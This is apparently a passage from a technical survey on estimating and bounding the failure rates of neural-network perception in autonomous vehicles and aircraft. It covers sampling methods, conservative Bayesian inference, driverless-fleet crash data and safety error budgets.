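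Failure rates can change over time too. CUBICS never discounts old evidence, so if a detector misses 1% of the first 10,000 people and 5% of the next 1,000, the estimate rises only to about 1.4%.

### Requirements for a degraded camera

Situations can also describe the state of the camera. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing list of 30 factors that degrade camera images and proposes that experts select the relevant ones. Its example has 22 factors in five groups: manufacturing variation, ageing, wear and dirt from use, the environment, and interference from other parts of the car. Each factor has two or three states. A lens scratch, for instance, can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection.

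The combinations of states within a group form a grid, and each row defines a range of conditions for a requirement. For example, one requirement is that when the car is 50 metres away, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, under all conditions in the first row of the grid for use. That row describes a camera with no degradation. Other rows would cover the same requirement with a scratched lens or a displaced camera. This makes a vague demand for robustness specific enough to test, and a reviewer can see which conditions have no requirement yet.

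The five grids have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows. Shahbeigi and colleagues remove contradictory combinations, but this shortens only the grid for use, from 144 rows to 108. The grids are manageable because they are separate; combining factors from different groups, such as an aged lens in low light, would give about 81 million rows. Their work is a position paper with illustrative expert judgements and no experiment, so it doesn't show whether the rows predict where a network fails.

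### Why coverage gives no failure rate

Situation coverage is the share of rows that the testers have tried. Suppose they test the network once in each of the 108 rows for use, and it passes every time. Coverage is 100%, but a network that fails 1% of the time in every row would have a 34% chance of the same result. If the network fails in three rows, the assessor still can't work out from coverage how often it will fail in use, because those rows might describe one drive in ten or one in a million.

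Zhao and colleagues make the same point about testing whole vehicles in traffic scenarios. Even full coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown, because it shows which conditions the testers tried, not how likely a failure is. Their own measure is the probability of failure per scenario (pfs). They calculate it by weighting the failure probability in each type of scenario, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car", by how often that type occurs. An assessor who knows these frequencies can therefore use scenario tests to estimate a failure rate. Testers often concentrate on difficult speeds and distances within each type, so they also have to correct for how often those occur.

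### Scenario-based or mile-based testing?

Zhao and colleagues compare how safe a vehicle is after engineers fix what each kind of testing reveals: mile-based testing, which samples scenarios at random, or scenario-based testing, which targets chosen types. They adapt a model from software testing with a single fault that causes a failure in a share q of scenarios, and assume that engineers remove the fault completely once a test exposes it. After t random scenarios, the expected pfs is

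q · (1 − q)ᵗ

With tᵢ tests of scenario type i, each of which has a probability dᵢ of exposing the fault, it is

q · Πᵢ (1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ

For example, suppose the fault affects one scenario in 10,000 and testers can run 10,000 tests. Scenario-based testers run 100 tests on each of 100 scenario types. If the fault occurs in only one type, the chance that it goes undetected depends on how common that type is.

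| Share of driving in the affected type | Fault survives mile-based testing | Fault survives scenario-based testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 37% | 37% |
| 20% | 37% | 95% |

Scenario-based testing is far better if the affected type is rare, because it tests that type more than ordinary driving would. If the type is common, scenario-based testing runs too many of its tests on other types. Zhao and colleagues write at one point that it leaves the lower pfs in this case, but by their formula it leaves the higher one. They conclude that neither method is always better. If the fault is equally easy to find in every type, scenario-based testing is better only when its tests expose the fault more often than random scenarios do.

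Testers run many scenarios in simulators, which may not produce the same failure rate as the road. Zhao and colleagues illustrate a check for this with 500 road scenarios, 17 of which end in a near miss (3.4%), and 2,000 simulated ones, 45 of which do (2.25%). They want 95% confidence that the two rates agree to within two percentage points, but reach only 83%. After engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios and passes the check. A further 50,000 simulated scenarios then give a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% range of 2.69% to 2.98%. That range applies only to the simulator, and the rate on the road could be well outside it because the check allowed a difference of two percentage points.

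### Getting more from each label

Stratified sampling can reduce the number of labels testers need. Testers divide the images into groups, called strata, and choose how many to label in each. They then estimate the overall failure rate by averaging the strata's failure rates, weighted by each stratum's share of all the recorded images. The estimate is unbiased however they divide the labels among the strata, as long as they pick the images within each stratum at random. The strata can be the operating situations or groups of images sorted by the network's confidence.

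*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, by Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), explains the gain through the law of total variance, which splits the variation in the network's results into variation within strata and variation between them. Sampling every stratum removes the variation between strata from the estimate's error. Labeling more examples from strata with more variable results reduces the error further.

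Li and colleagues gave 20% of the labels to the most confident 80% of answers and 40% to each of the next two tenths. For networks that read handwritten digits, this reduced the variance of the estimate to between 20% and 38% of that of simple random sampling. Then they trained networks on data with swapped labels, such as 8 for 0, so that confidence no longer indicated which answers were correct. The variance rose to about three times that of random sampling. The way they divided the labels accounts for this. If all three strata have the same failure rate, the variance is

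0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25

times that of random sampling. The estimate is still unbiased, but the tester would need more than three times as many labels for the same precision.

As an alternative, Li and colleagues chose images whose activity patterns in the network's last hidden layer matched those of the whole dataset. This method needed about half as many labels as random sampling. It also worked for networks that predict steering angles, including when images had altered lighting or small blocked areas.

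Other methods deliberately select likely failures. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, introduced DeepEST, which usually picks images that resemble suspected failures but picks one at random 20% of the time. To keep the estimate unbiased, it gives less weight to failures it was more likely to pick. With 200 labels, one version found an average of 65 of the 132 errors made by a digit-recognition network, while random sampling found fewer than three. On a less accurate network with 100 categories, the same version found 131 errors and random sampling found 57, but the mean squared error of the version's estimate was 3.3 times as large. A tester who wants examples for retraining may therefore choose a different method from an assessor who wants a precise failure rate.

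*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight methods on 11 networks. Stratified sampling was among the three most precise methods in 22 of 24 comparisons and simple random sampling in 12, which the researchers found surprising. When a method favours suspicious images, a single image that the network gets wrong with high confidence can distort the estimate. If a failing image was 100 times less likely to be picked than average, it counts as 100 failures. In a sample of 200, this one image raises the estimated failure rate by 50 percentage points. DeepEST prevents this by picking some images at random, which keeps any failure from counting more than about five times.

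*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) divides images into strata and samples suspicious images more often within each one. With 100 labels on a digit network with a 1% error rate, this method was about nine times as efficient as random sampling. With 750 labels on a photograph classifier with a 19% error rate, it was only 1.6 times as efficient, and it worked slightly better without the strata.

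A second program can also supply approximate labels for all the images. Suppose it flags 3% of 10,000 images as failures. On 200 randomly chosen images that people also check, it flags 2.5%, while the people find 4%. The assessor adds the difference of 1.5 percentage points to the 3% and gets 4.5%. This method is called prediction-powered inference, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased even if the program's judgements are not. But *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the checked images have to come from the same population as the rest. If people check only clear-day images, the correction may be wrong for fog. An assessor who plans to change the weights of the situations later therefore needs some human labels from each situation.

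## How much confidence tests and operation can give

A safety case needs a confidence bound on the failure rate, because a reviewer has to know whether the tests would have exposed a network that is too unreliable. An estimate alone doesn't show how far it could be from the true rate. A network that misclassifies 10 of 10,000 test images and one that misclassifies 1 of 1,000 both have an estimated pmi of 0.1%, but with 95% confidence the true value is at most 0.17% for the first and 0.47% for the second.

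### Tests without failures

The simplest bound applies to a network that passes every test. Suppose it misclassifies each input with probability p, and the tester draws n inputs independently from the operational profile. The network then passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have confidence C in the bound, the tester needs this probability to be no more than 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

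n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| Claimed bound p | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Lowering the bound on the failure probability by a factor of ten takes ten times as many tests, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more. To claim a bound of 0.001 with 95% confidence, the tester needs 2,995 tests if none fail and about 4,740 if one fails.

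Here, 95% confidence means that a network with a failure rate above p would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that the network has a 95% chance of being better than p. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, describe these as two radically different notions. Suppose that one in ten of the networks submitted for assessment never fails, and the rest fail on slightly more than one input in 1,000. Out of 1,000 such networks, all 100 that never fail pass 2,995 tests, and so do about 45 of the other 900. A network that has passed therefore has only a 69% chance of being one that never fails. To calculate that chance, an assessor needs to know something about the network before the tests begin.

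### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

The most critical systems would need an impractical amount of testing. A common target for an aircraft's flight controls is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the formula, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that some systems need to be more reliable than any feasible amount of testing can demonstrate.

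They also showed that a failure-free record is weak evidence of future reliability. If an assessor starts with no preference among possible failure rates, a system that has run for t hours without failure has a probability of t/(t + s) of running for another s hours without one. After a thousand failure-free hours, the probability of another thousand is therefore only 50%.

Running several independently written programs side by side doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that the calculated benefit depends on the programs failing independently, which no experiment can establish at such low failure rates.

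Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same arithmetic to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Demonstrating a 20% improvement would take about 5 billion miles, and a fleet that was exactly 20% better would cause about 43 deaths on average over that distance.

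### What driverless fleets have recorded

Ten years later, one fleet has driven about as many miles as the first of these figures. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million up to the end of March, so at the same pace the fleet would have passed 275 million in July.

That doesn't settle the question of fatal crashes. The 2013 human rate implies about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with none would only just support the claim. Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. The human figure also covers all American roads, whereas Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas.

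The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger because they are more common. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. This implies 3 crashes where the human benchmark predicts 58. With 95% confidence, the underlying rate is at most 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. The result is less clear in individual cities. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no such crash in 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about two, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

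An independent study found a smaller but still large reduction for crashes of all severities. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only the crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there were few data. Other companies cannot be compared in the same way because, IIHS found, only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless miles.

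A mile also doesn't always represent the same exposure. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. A crash on one of those miles can't injure a rider, but it can still injure people outside the car. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployment have fallen about as much as crashes with injuries.

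The most serious limitation for an assessor is that Waymo pools miles from all its software releases, while the formula assumes one unchanging system. The pooled record shows that the service has been safer than human drivers on average, but not that the latest release is. Waymo itself relies on a separate safety case to decide whether a release is ready.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors usually know something about a system before its final tests, and Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge. They express their beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and update it with the test results to obtain the posterior. But a complete prior specifies a probability for every range of failure rates, and nobody has evidence for so much detail. If the tests produce few or no failures, the invented details can determine the conclusion.

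Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only the beliefs that an assessor can justify. In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed for autonomous vehicles, it works as follows for a claim that the failure rate is at most p = 0.001:

1. The assessor states some partial prior knowledge. For example, the engineers aimed for a failure rate of at most ε = 0.0001, and the assessor is θ = 90% sure that they achieved it.
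2. This statement defines a set of admissible priors. The 90% may lie anywhere between 0 and ε, and the other 10% anywhere above ε.
3. The assessor looks for the admissible prior that gives the least confidence in the claim after the tests. If the tests produce no failures, this prior puts the 90% exactly at ε, where a good network is least likely to have passed. It puts the 10% just above p, where a network that violates the claim is most likely to have passed.
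4. The assessor updates this worst-case prior with the test results.

After n failure-free tests, the result is

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If the assessor is 90% sure that the engineers met their target (θ = 90%), confidence reaches 95% after 830 tests instead of 2,995. If the assessor were only 10% sure, it would take 5,710 tests.

Most of the confidence in the first case comes from the prior. The odds that the network meets its target are 9 to 1 before the tests, and the tests only have to raise them to 19 to 1, which corresponds to 95% confidence. An assessor who was 95% sure at the start would need no tests. A network with a failure rate just above 0.001 has a 44% chance of passing all 830 tests.

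Strong prior confidence can similarly reduce the driving needed to support a safety claim for cars. Zhao and colleagues consider an assessor who is 90% sure that a car meets its engineers' target of a fatal accident rate a hundred times lower than the human rate. This assessor needs 69 million fatality-free miles, rather than 275 million, to conclude with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. No amount of fatality-free driving can support a claim that the rate is below the target, because the prior knowledge gives no reason to prefer any lower rate.

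If one of the tests in the example fails, the worst case becomes a prior in which a good network almost never fails, because the failure is then strong evidence that the network is not good. The assessor therefore has to state a lower limit for the failure rate, which made no difference before the failure. If the limit is two in a million, the network needs about 7,000 tests with no second failure to reach 95% confidence. If the limit is 10⁻¹⁵, the value that Zhao and colleagues use for cars, the network needs about 28,400 tests, four times as many.

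Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is conservative only for the claim that the assessor has chosen. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out that different claims have different worst-case priors. After 100 failure-free tests in the example, the worst-case prior for the bound of 0.001 gives an expected failure rate of 0.018%. But another admissible prior, which puts the 10% of prior probability near a failure rate of 1%, gives 0.049%. An assessor who reused the first prior to predict the number of failures would underestimate it by a factor of 2.7 while believing the prediction was cautious.

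Salako and Muhammad's formula gives the worst-case probability that a system will handle the next m inputs correctly. With the same prior knowledge, 1,000 failure-free tests guarantee at least an 88% probability that the system will also handle the next 1,000 inputs correctly. Claims about a limited period suit gradual deployment. In 2022, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini proposed a scheme in which an operator starts with a small fleet, limits the risk while there is little evidence, and expands the fleet as the record of safe operation grows.

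### Robustness results as prior knowledge

For a neural network, the prior could come from the robustness measurements described in earlier sections. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues proposed this at SAFECOMP 2020 in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*. Their framework uses CBI to combine partial prior knowledge from verification and other development work with operational data. Salako and Muhammad also list robustness analyses among the evidence that can inform prior confidence, along with independent tests, the quality of the development process and experience with comparable systems.

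An assessor can use a robustness result to justify a prior only if they believe it is evidence about failures in use. A proof that small pixel changes don't alter the network's answers is no reason to expect a low pmi if most failures come from fog. The result must also apply to the same network and operational profile as the later tests. The assessor can't use the same images both to justify the prior and as failure-free test results.

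A statistical bound holds only if the method's assumptions do, so an assessor has to account for doubt about them before using the bound as a prior belief. Suppose a cell-based assessment gives a pmi of at most 0.0001 with 97.5% confidence. Using 97.5% as θ would make further tests unnecessary for a claim of 0.001 with 95% confidence. But if the assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that the assumptions hold, and gives the result no credit otherwise, θ falls to 0.8 × 97.5% = 78%. The network then has to pass 1,865 tests to support the claim.

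The 80% needs support too. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with earlier systems that passed similar checks and finding what fraction of them proved as good as the checks implied. The published record for pmi estimates is short and discouraging, since the supposed upper bound was too low in all three practice problems on the unit square. An assessor could hardly justify a θ of 90% from that record alone.

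Zhao and colleagues place more hope in the vehicle's safety subsystems. A simple monitor that can stop the car may not need machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The resulting prior confidence is about accidents of the whole vehicle and doesn't depend on a low error rate in the perception network.

### Logs that don't separate false alarms from misses

The level of detail in an operational log also affects what an assessor can claim. Some logs record the type of each failure, while others record only the number of failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026) analyse this problem for their safety monitor, which can fail through a false alarm (a needless intervention), with probability P, or a miss, with probability Q. The claim concerns the total failure rate, P + Q.

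The assessor is 90% sure that the total failure rate is no more than a target of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision. The assessor also rules out extremely low failure rates, either for the total alone or for false alarms and misses separately. Combining these two options with the two kinds of log gives four cases, and Salako and Muhammad prove a theorem for the lowest justifiable confidence in each.

All four theorems give the same result until the monitor fails, and then their results differ. The table assumes that the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, which is enough for 95% confidence in a bound less than 1% above the target. The last column shows roughly how many more correct decisions would restore that confidence.

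| Does the log record the type of failure? | Lower limit on | Further correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No | Total failure rate | 10 billion |
| No | Each type of failure | 10 billion |
| Yes | Total failure rate | No number is enough |
| Yes | Each type of failure | 10 trillion |

A good monitor might fail almost entirely in one way. If the log records only "a failure", that event is nearly as likely with a monitor that just meets its target as with one that falls slightly short of it. But the prior knowledge allows for good monitors whose failures are practically all misses, and these would almost never raise a false alarm. If the log records a false alarm, the most sceptical assessor therefore concludes that the monitor is probably not a good one. If the assessor can't rule out a false-alarm rate of exactly zero, confidence drops to zero and stays there.

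An assessor with the less detailed log may therefore choose the worst-case prior, believe the analysis is cautious, and still ask for a thousandth of the evidence they would ask for with the detailed log. A CBI result is guaranteed to be the worst case only for the information and statistical model used. For incomplete logs, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible split of the failures into false alarms and misses, and reporting the lowest.

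The enormous gap depends on the extreme numbers in their scenario, where the lower limits are 10⁻¹⁵ and the claim is almost as strong as the target. The gap shrinks with values closer to those of a perception network. For a target of 0.0001, a claim of 0.001, 90% prior confidence and a lower limit of one in a million for each type, their formulas require about 7,000 tests after one failure of unknown type and 8,500 after one of known type. Recording the failure type still matters, but ignoring it here doesn't make the claim meaningless.

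Even a detailed log may contain wrong labels. The recording usually shows whether a manoeuvre the monitor allowed was dangerous, but it can't show what would have happened if the monitor hadn't made the car brake. Analysts have to simulate that, including other drivers' reactions, before they can call the intervention a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad's theorems assume these labels are correct.

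### Dependence between successive inputs

All the bounds so far assume that each input is an independent draw from the profile. A moving car's consecutive inputs are not independent, so the bounds can be badly wrong. Suppose a classifier fails on every image on one day in 100, perhaps because of low winter sun, and never on other days. Its pmi is 1%. If failures were independent, 10,000 images would almost certainly include some. But if all 10,000 come from one day, there is a 99% chance that none of them shows a failure. Supporting a bound of 1% with 95% confidence would take 299 randomly chosen days without a failure, however many images the camera records each day.

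One response is to count larger units. Zhao and colleagues note in their paper on scenario-based testing that a "demand" can be a scenario, a mission or a whole trip, as long as the assessor can justify independence at that level. Larger units are closer to independent, but there are fewer of them, and their failure rate is no longer the pmi.

Another response is to include doubt about independence in the inference. Salako and Muhammad do this with a Markov model, in which the probability of the next outcome depends on the last one. The assessor states a confidence η that the outcomes are independent. In their example, the claim is a failure rate of at most 1%, and the target is 0.01%. If η is below 100%, the worst-case confidence in the claim first rises with the number of failure-free decisions, then falls toward zero. The closer η is to 100%, the longer the result agrees with the one that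 assumes independence.

A longer failure-free record can reduce confidence, as a simplified version of the calculation shows. Suppose the assessor assigns a 90% probability that the network fails independently at the target rate of 1 in 10,000, and a 9% probability that it fails independently on slightly more than 1% of inputs. The remaining 1% is the probability that it fails on 2% of inputs, but in such long and rare stretches that a test run has a 98% chance of missing them all. After 500 failure-free inputs, confidence that the network meets the target rises from 90% to 99%. After 10,000 it is 97%, and after 50,000 only 38%. By then, even a network that meets the target should have failed about five times, so clustered failures are a better explanation for the clean record.

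This decline depends on assuming that the good network is no better than its target. An assessor with evidence that the network may be much better would see a smaller decline, or none. The example shows that recording more of the same drives can't remove a doubt about clustering. The assessor needs evidence from conditions that vary independently, such as different days, places and cameras. Even a slight doubt of this kind is worth taking seriously, since earlier CBI studies cited by Salako and Muhammad found that small departures from independence can have a large effect.

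### Reusing evidence after conditions change

Zhao and colleagues extend CBI so that a company that has tested a car in city A can use the results when assessing it for city B. The assessor states a confidence φ that the failure rate in city B is no higher than in city A. This avoids both discarding the results, which would waste information, and treating them as if they came from city B, which would assume that the two cities are equally safe.

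In their example, the car has driven 69 million miles in A without a fatal accident, enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe there as a human driver. If φ is 100%, it needs no further miles in B. If φ is 99%, it needs 19 million, and if φ is 80%, it needs 170 million. The last figure is larger than 69 million because the assessor has a strong prior belief about A but believes only that B is probably no worse.

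More evidence from city A helps only up to a point. A moderately long clean record there suggests that the car is safe in both cities, but an extremely long one suggests instead that A is exceptionally easy for the car and B is not. The initial doubt about B then grows, and it takes more miles in B to overcome it.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a similar model for the same car in winter and summer. The assessor is 80% sure, for each season separately, that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, they report 84.4% confidence that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%. In their example, these winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and the gain levels off as the winter evidence grows.

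The reported confidence levels appear to be too high for a worst case. Consider an assessor who gives 80% to a summer failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and 20% to a rate just above 1 in 1,000. This fits the stated constraints, and 200 summer scenarios raise the assessor's confidence only to 82.7%. With the 1,000 winter scenarios as well, the following beliefs also fit and give 84.7%:

- 70% that the rate is 1 in 10,000 in both seasons
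- 10% that it is just above 1 in 1,000 in both
- 10% that the car never fails in winter but has a rate just above 1 in 1,000 in summer
- 10% that it always fails in winter but has a rate of 1 in 10,000 in summer

The fourth belief is absurd and the third somewhat so, but the stated prior knowledge excludes neither. With 10,000 winter scenarios, the same beliefs give 75.5%, so the guaranteed confidence eventually falls rather than leveling off, as in the example of the two cities. An assessor could prevent this by justifying further constraints, for instance that the failure rates in the two seasons differ by no more than a factor of ten.

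### What retraining does to old evidence

A retrained network is a new system, even if its developers changed only a few training images. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states the strict rule that test results support a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software, and that each version needs some road testing.

Zhao and colleagues offer a less strict alternative, which treats the old and new versions like cities A and B. The more confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse, the fewer miles the new version needs to drive. The value of the old version's record therefore depends on evidence that retraining did not make the system worse, such as comparisons of the two versions in a simulator.

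A trend of improvement is not enough to show that an autonomous car is safe. Companies that test on public roads report disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the software, and these tend to become rarer over the years. Zhao and colleagues fitted statistical models to Waymo's disengagement data and found the models useful for planning tests. They warn against using the models to show safety, because an update can make a car worse even if most updates make it better. After such an update, the model would still predict improvement until the new version began to fail. The number of disengagements also depends on the human drivers, who may intervene needlessly or overlook a danger.

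After a software update, evidence about a perception network is easier to renew than evidence about a whole car. The correct label of a recorded image doesn't depend on the network, so testers can run the new version on the same 2,995 images overnight. They can't reuse road miles this way, because a car that drives differently would have met different situations.

The repeated test is valid only if the developers haven't used those images for training or to choose between versions. Suppose they retrain a network ten times, and each version has a failure rate of 0.001. Each has a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. If the versions fail independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes, and the developers could then present it with a claim of 95% confidence. To avoid this, an assessor can keep a set of images that the developers never see and replace it once its results have influenced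 the design.

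## Deriving the network's error budget from the system's safety target

An assessor may be able to show with 95% confidence that a network misclassifies at most one input in 1,000. Whether that error rate is good enough depends on what the vehicle does with the network's output and on how much risk people will accept from the vehicle. Engineers therefore also start from a tolerable risk for the whole system and derive a limit on the network's errors.

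### How safe is safe enough?

No standard gives a generally accepted risk limit for systems that rely on machine learning, so Dong and colleagues look at principles that regulators already apply to other technology.

| Principle | Rule |
|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | British law requires operators to reduce a risk until further reduction would take unreasonable cost or effort |
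| Globally at least equivalent (GALE) | French law requires a new railway system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones |
| Substantial equivalence | A new medical device in the United States must be equivalent to one already on the market |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | A new system must not significantly raise the risk for the group of people with the lowest natural death rate |

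ALARP alone doesn't produce a number, because the acceptable risk depends on what further safety would cost. The equivalence rules do produce one if the older system's accident rate is known. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took this approach in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which says that introducing AI should create no more risk than an equivalent traditional system.

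Many autonomous systems replace a person rather than an older machine, so Dong and colleagues consider average human performance the most promising reference. Somebody still has to choose how much better than a human the system should be. Published targets for self-driving cars range from as safe as a human driver to a hundred times safer, and the limit on the network's errors varies by the same factor. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car that only matches it is less safe than a sober, rested driver.

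### From hazards to a fault tree

To find out which errors could cause harm, engineers often use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. A team of people with different specialities goes through the design and asks what would happen if each part deviated from its intended behaviour. The team bases its questions on guide words such as "no", "too much" and "too late", which makes it less likely to overlook a deviation that no member has seen.

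Dong and colleagues applied the method to their simulated underwater vehicle, which inspects objects such as pipelines and then docks by itself. They wanted it to recognise every object it must inspect, avoid collisions, keep a minimum distance from the objects, and dock safely. In the study, the guide word "wrong value" is applied to the data that pass from object detection to path planning. The cause is a misclassification, and the consequences range from a failed inspection to a collision. Possible remedies include acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects, and keeping the vehicle further away when it is uncertain. A remedy can introduce new safety requirements, so the team repeats the study.

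A single deviation can have several causes and consequences, so the HAZOP results are hard to use directly in a calculation. The researchers therefore write out chains of events, each from one cause to one consequence, and combine them into a fault tree. In their published example, the top event is the loss of a safe distance, and a misclassification leads to it through three intermediate events.

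Logic gates connect the events. At an OR gate, any one of the events below is enough to cause the event above, while at an AND gate, all of them have to happen. If the events below are independent and rare, their probabilities roughly add at an OR gate and multiply at an AND gate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vehicle may lose its safe distance in at most one mission in 10,000, and the engineers allocate half of this to misclassifications. Acoustic guidance prevents the consequences of 99 in 100 dangerous misclassifications, so the classifier may make a dangerous error in one mission in 200 (1/200 × 1/100 = 1/20,000). If it has to recognise 50 objects per mission, its tolerable pmi, counting only dangerous errors, is one in 10,000. Without acoustic guidance, it would be one in a million.

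The engineers could have divided the risk differently. Dong and colleagues expect that finding the most practical division will take several rounds of "what if" calculations. If the classifier still misses its target after retraining, the engineers can improve another component instead.

Their own fault tree has no numerical target for its top event. They suggest basing the target on the performance of the human divers and remote operators who do such inspections today, but warn that there may be too little data on how often these people fail, and urge manufacturers and operators to collect it. Until someone sets a target, nobody can use a pmi estimate to show that the vehicle's network is safe enough.

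### A braking system for taxiing aircraft

Aviation has the numerical targets that underwater inspection lacks. Pai uses them to derive requirements for a network that detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The network is part of an emergency braking system that Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) had assessed in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. The network checks each image from a forward-facing camera for a sign, and further software confirms the sign if the network has detected it in enough of 12 images. The system can then warn the crew or apply the brakes, but Pai considers only the warning.

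The pilot is still responsible for seeing the sign, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure. American guidance allows minor failures with a probability of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour. The same network would face stricter requirements in another role. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) and slides from the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics in Munich describe three versions of a similar system. Each version has an assurance level, which sets how rigorous its development has to be. The levels range from E (no safety effect) to A (catastrophic failures).

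| What the system does | Assurance level |
|---|---|
| Shows signs to the pilot, who stays in full control | D |
| Warns or brakes in dangerous situations, but the pilot can override it | C |
| Supports autonomous taxiing | A or B |

In the braking example, the fault tree assigns missed signs a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. This is a tenth of what the guidance allows for a minor failure over an average flight of four hours. An aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight on average, so the final budget is half as large, 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states it per taxi operation, which makes sense if the aircraft meets one sign on the way to the runway and one on the way back. The perception component may therefore miss one sign in 5,000.

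The figure of 12 images comes from the time available to detect a sign. The system has to detect signs from up to 85 metres away. At the maximum taxiing speed of 15.43 metres per second, the aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, which is enough for 12 images at roughly ten a second.

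### From missed signs to missed images

Pai requires at least 6 detections in 12 images to confirm a sign. The system therefore misses a sign if the network misses it in 7 or more images. If each miss has probability p and is independent of the others, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and

Pr(missed sign) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the 12 images. For p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the total is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one image in ten would thus miss only one sign in 20,000, which is a quarter of the budget. The system reaches the full budget at p = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

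The tolerable miss rate depends heavily on how many detections the system requires. The formula gives these limits for the same budget:

| Detections required out of 12 | Highest tolerable miss rate per image |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 6 | 12.4% |
| 7 | 8.3% |
| 12 | 0.0017% |

Requiring only one detection would set the least strict standard for the network but would cause many false warnings. If false detections occurred independently in 1% of images, 11% of 12-image sets would contain at least one. Pai's calculation covers only approaches where a sign is present, and Pai concedes that the requirements are too optimistic until they account for false detections.

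Pai also limits the share of missed images in any set of 12 to 0.187, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation. As a strict limit, this conflicts with the other requirements. It allows only two misses in 12, but a network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would miss three or more images for 11% of signs, and the system confirms a sign even after six misses. The figure would make more sense as a trigger for investigating a particular sign.

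### The size of the test set

A tester can't measure the true miss rate exactly, so Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many images are needed. In its two-sided form, it requires

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent samples to keep the chance of an error larger than ε below δ. Pai chooses δ = 0.001 and sets ε to 0.012, half the distance between the required miss rate of 0.1 and the limit of 0.124. The result is 26,393 images. If the network misses at most 10% of them, the assessor can be confident that its true miss rate is at most 11.2%. By the binomial formula, the system would then miss about one sign in 9,500.

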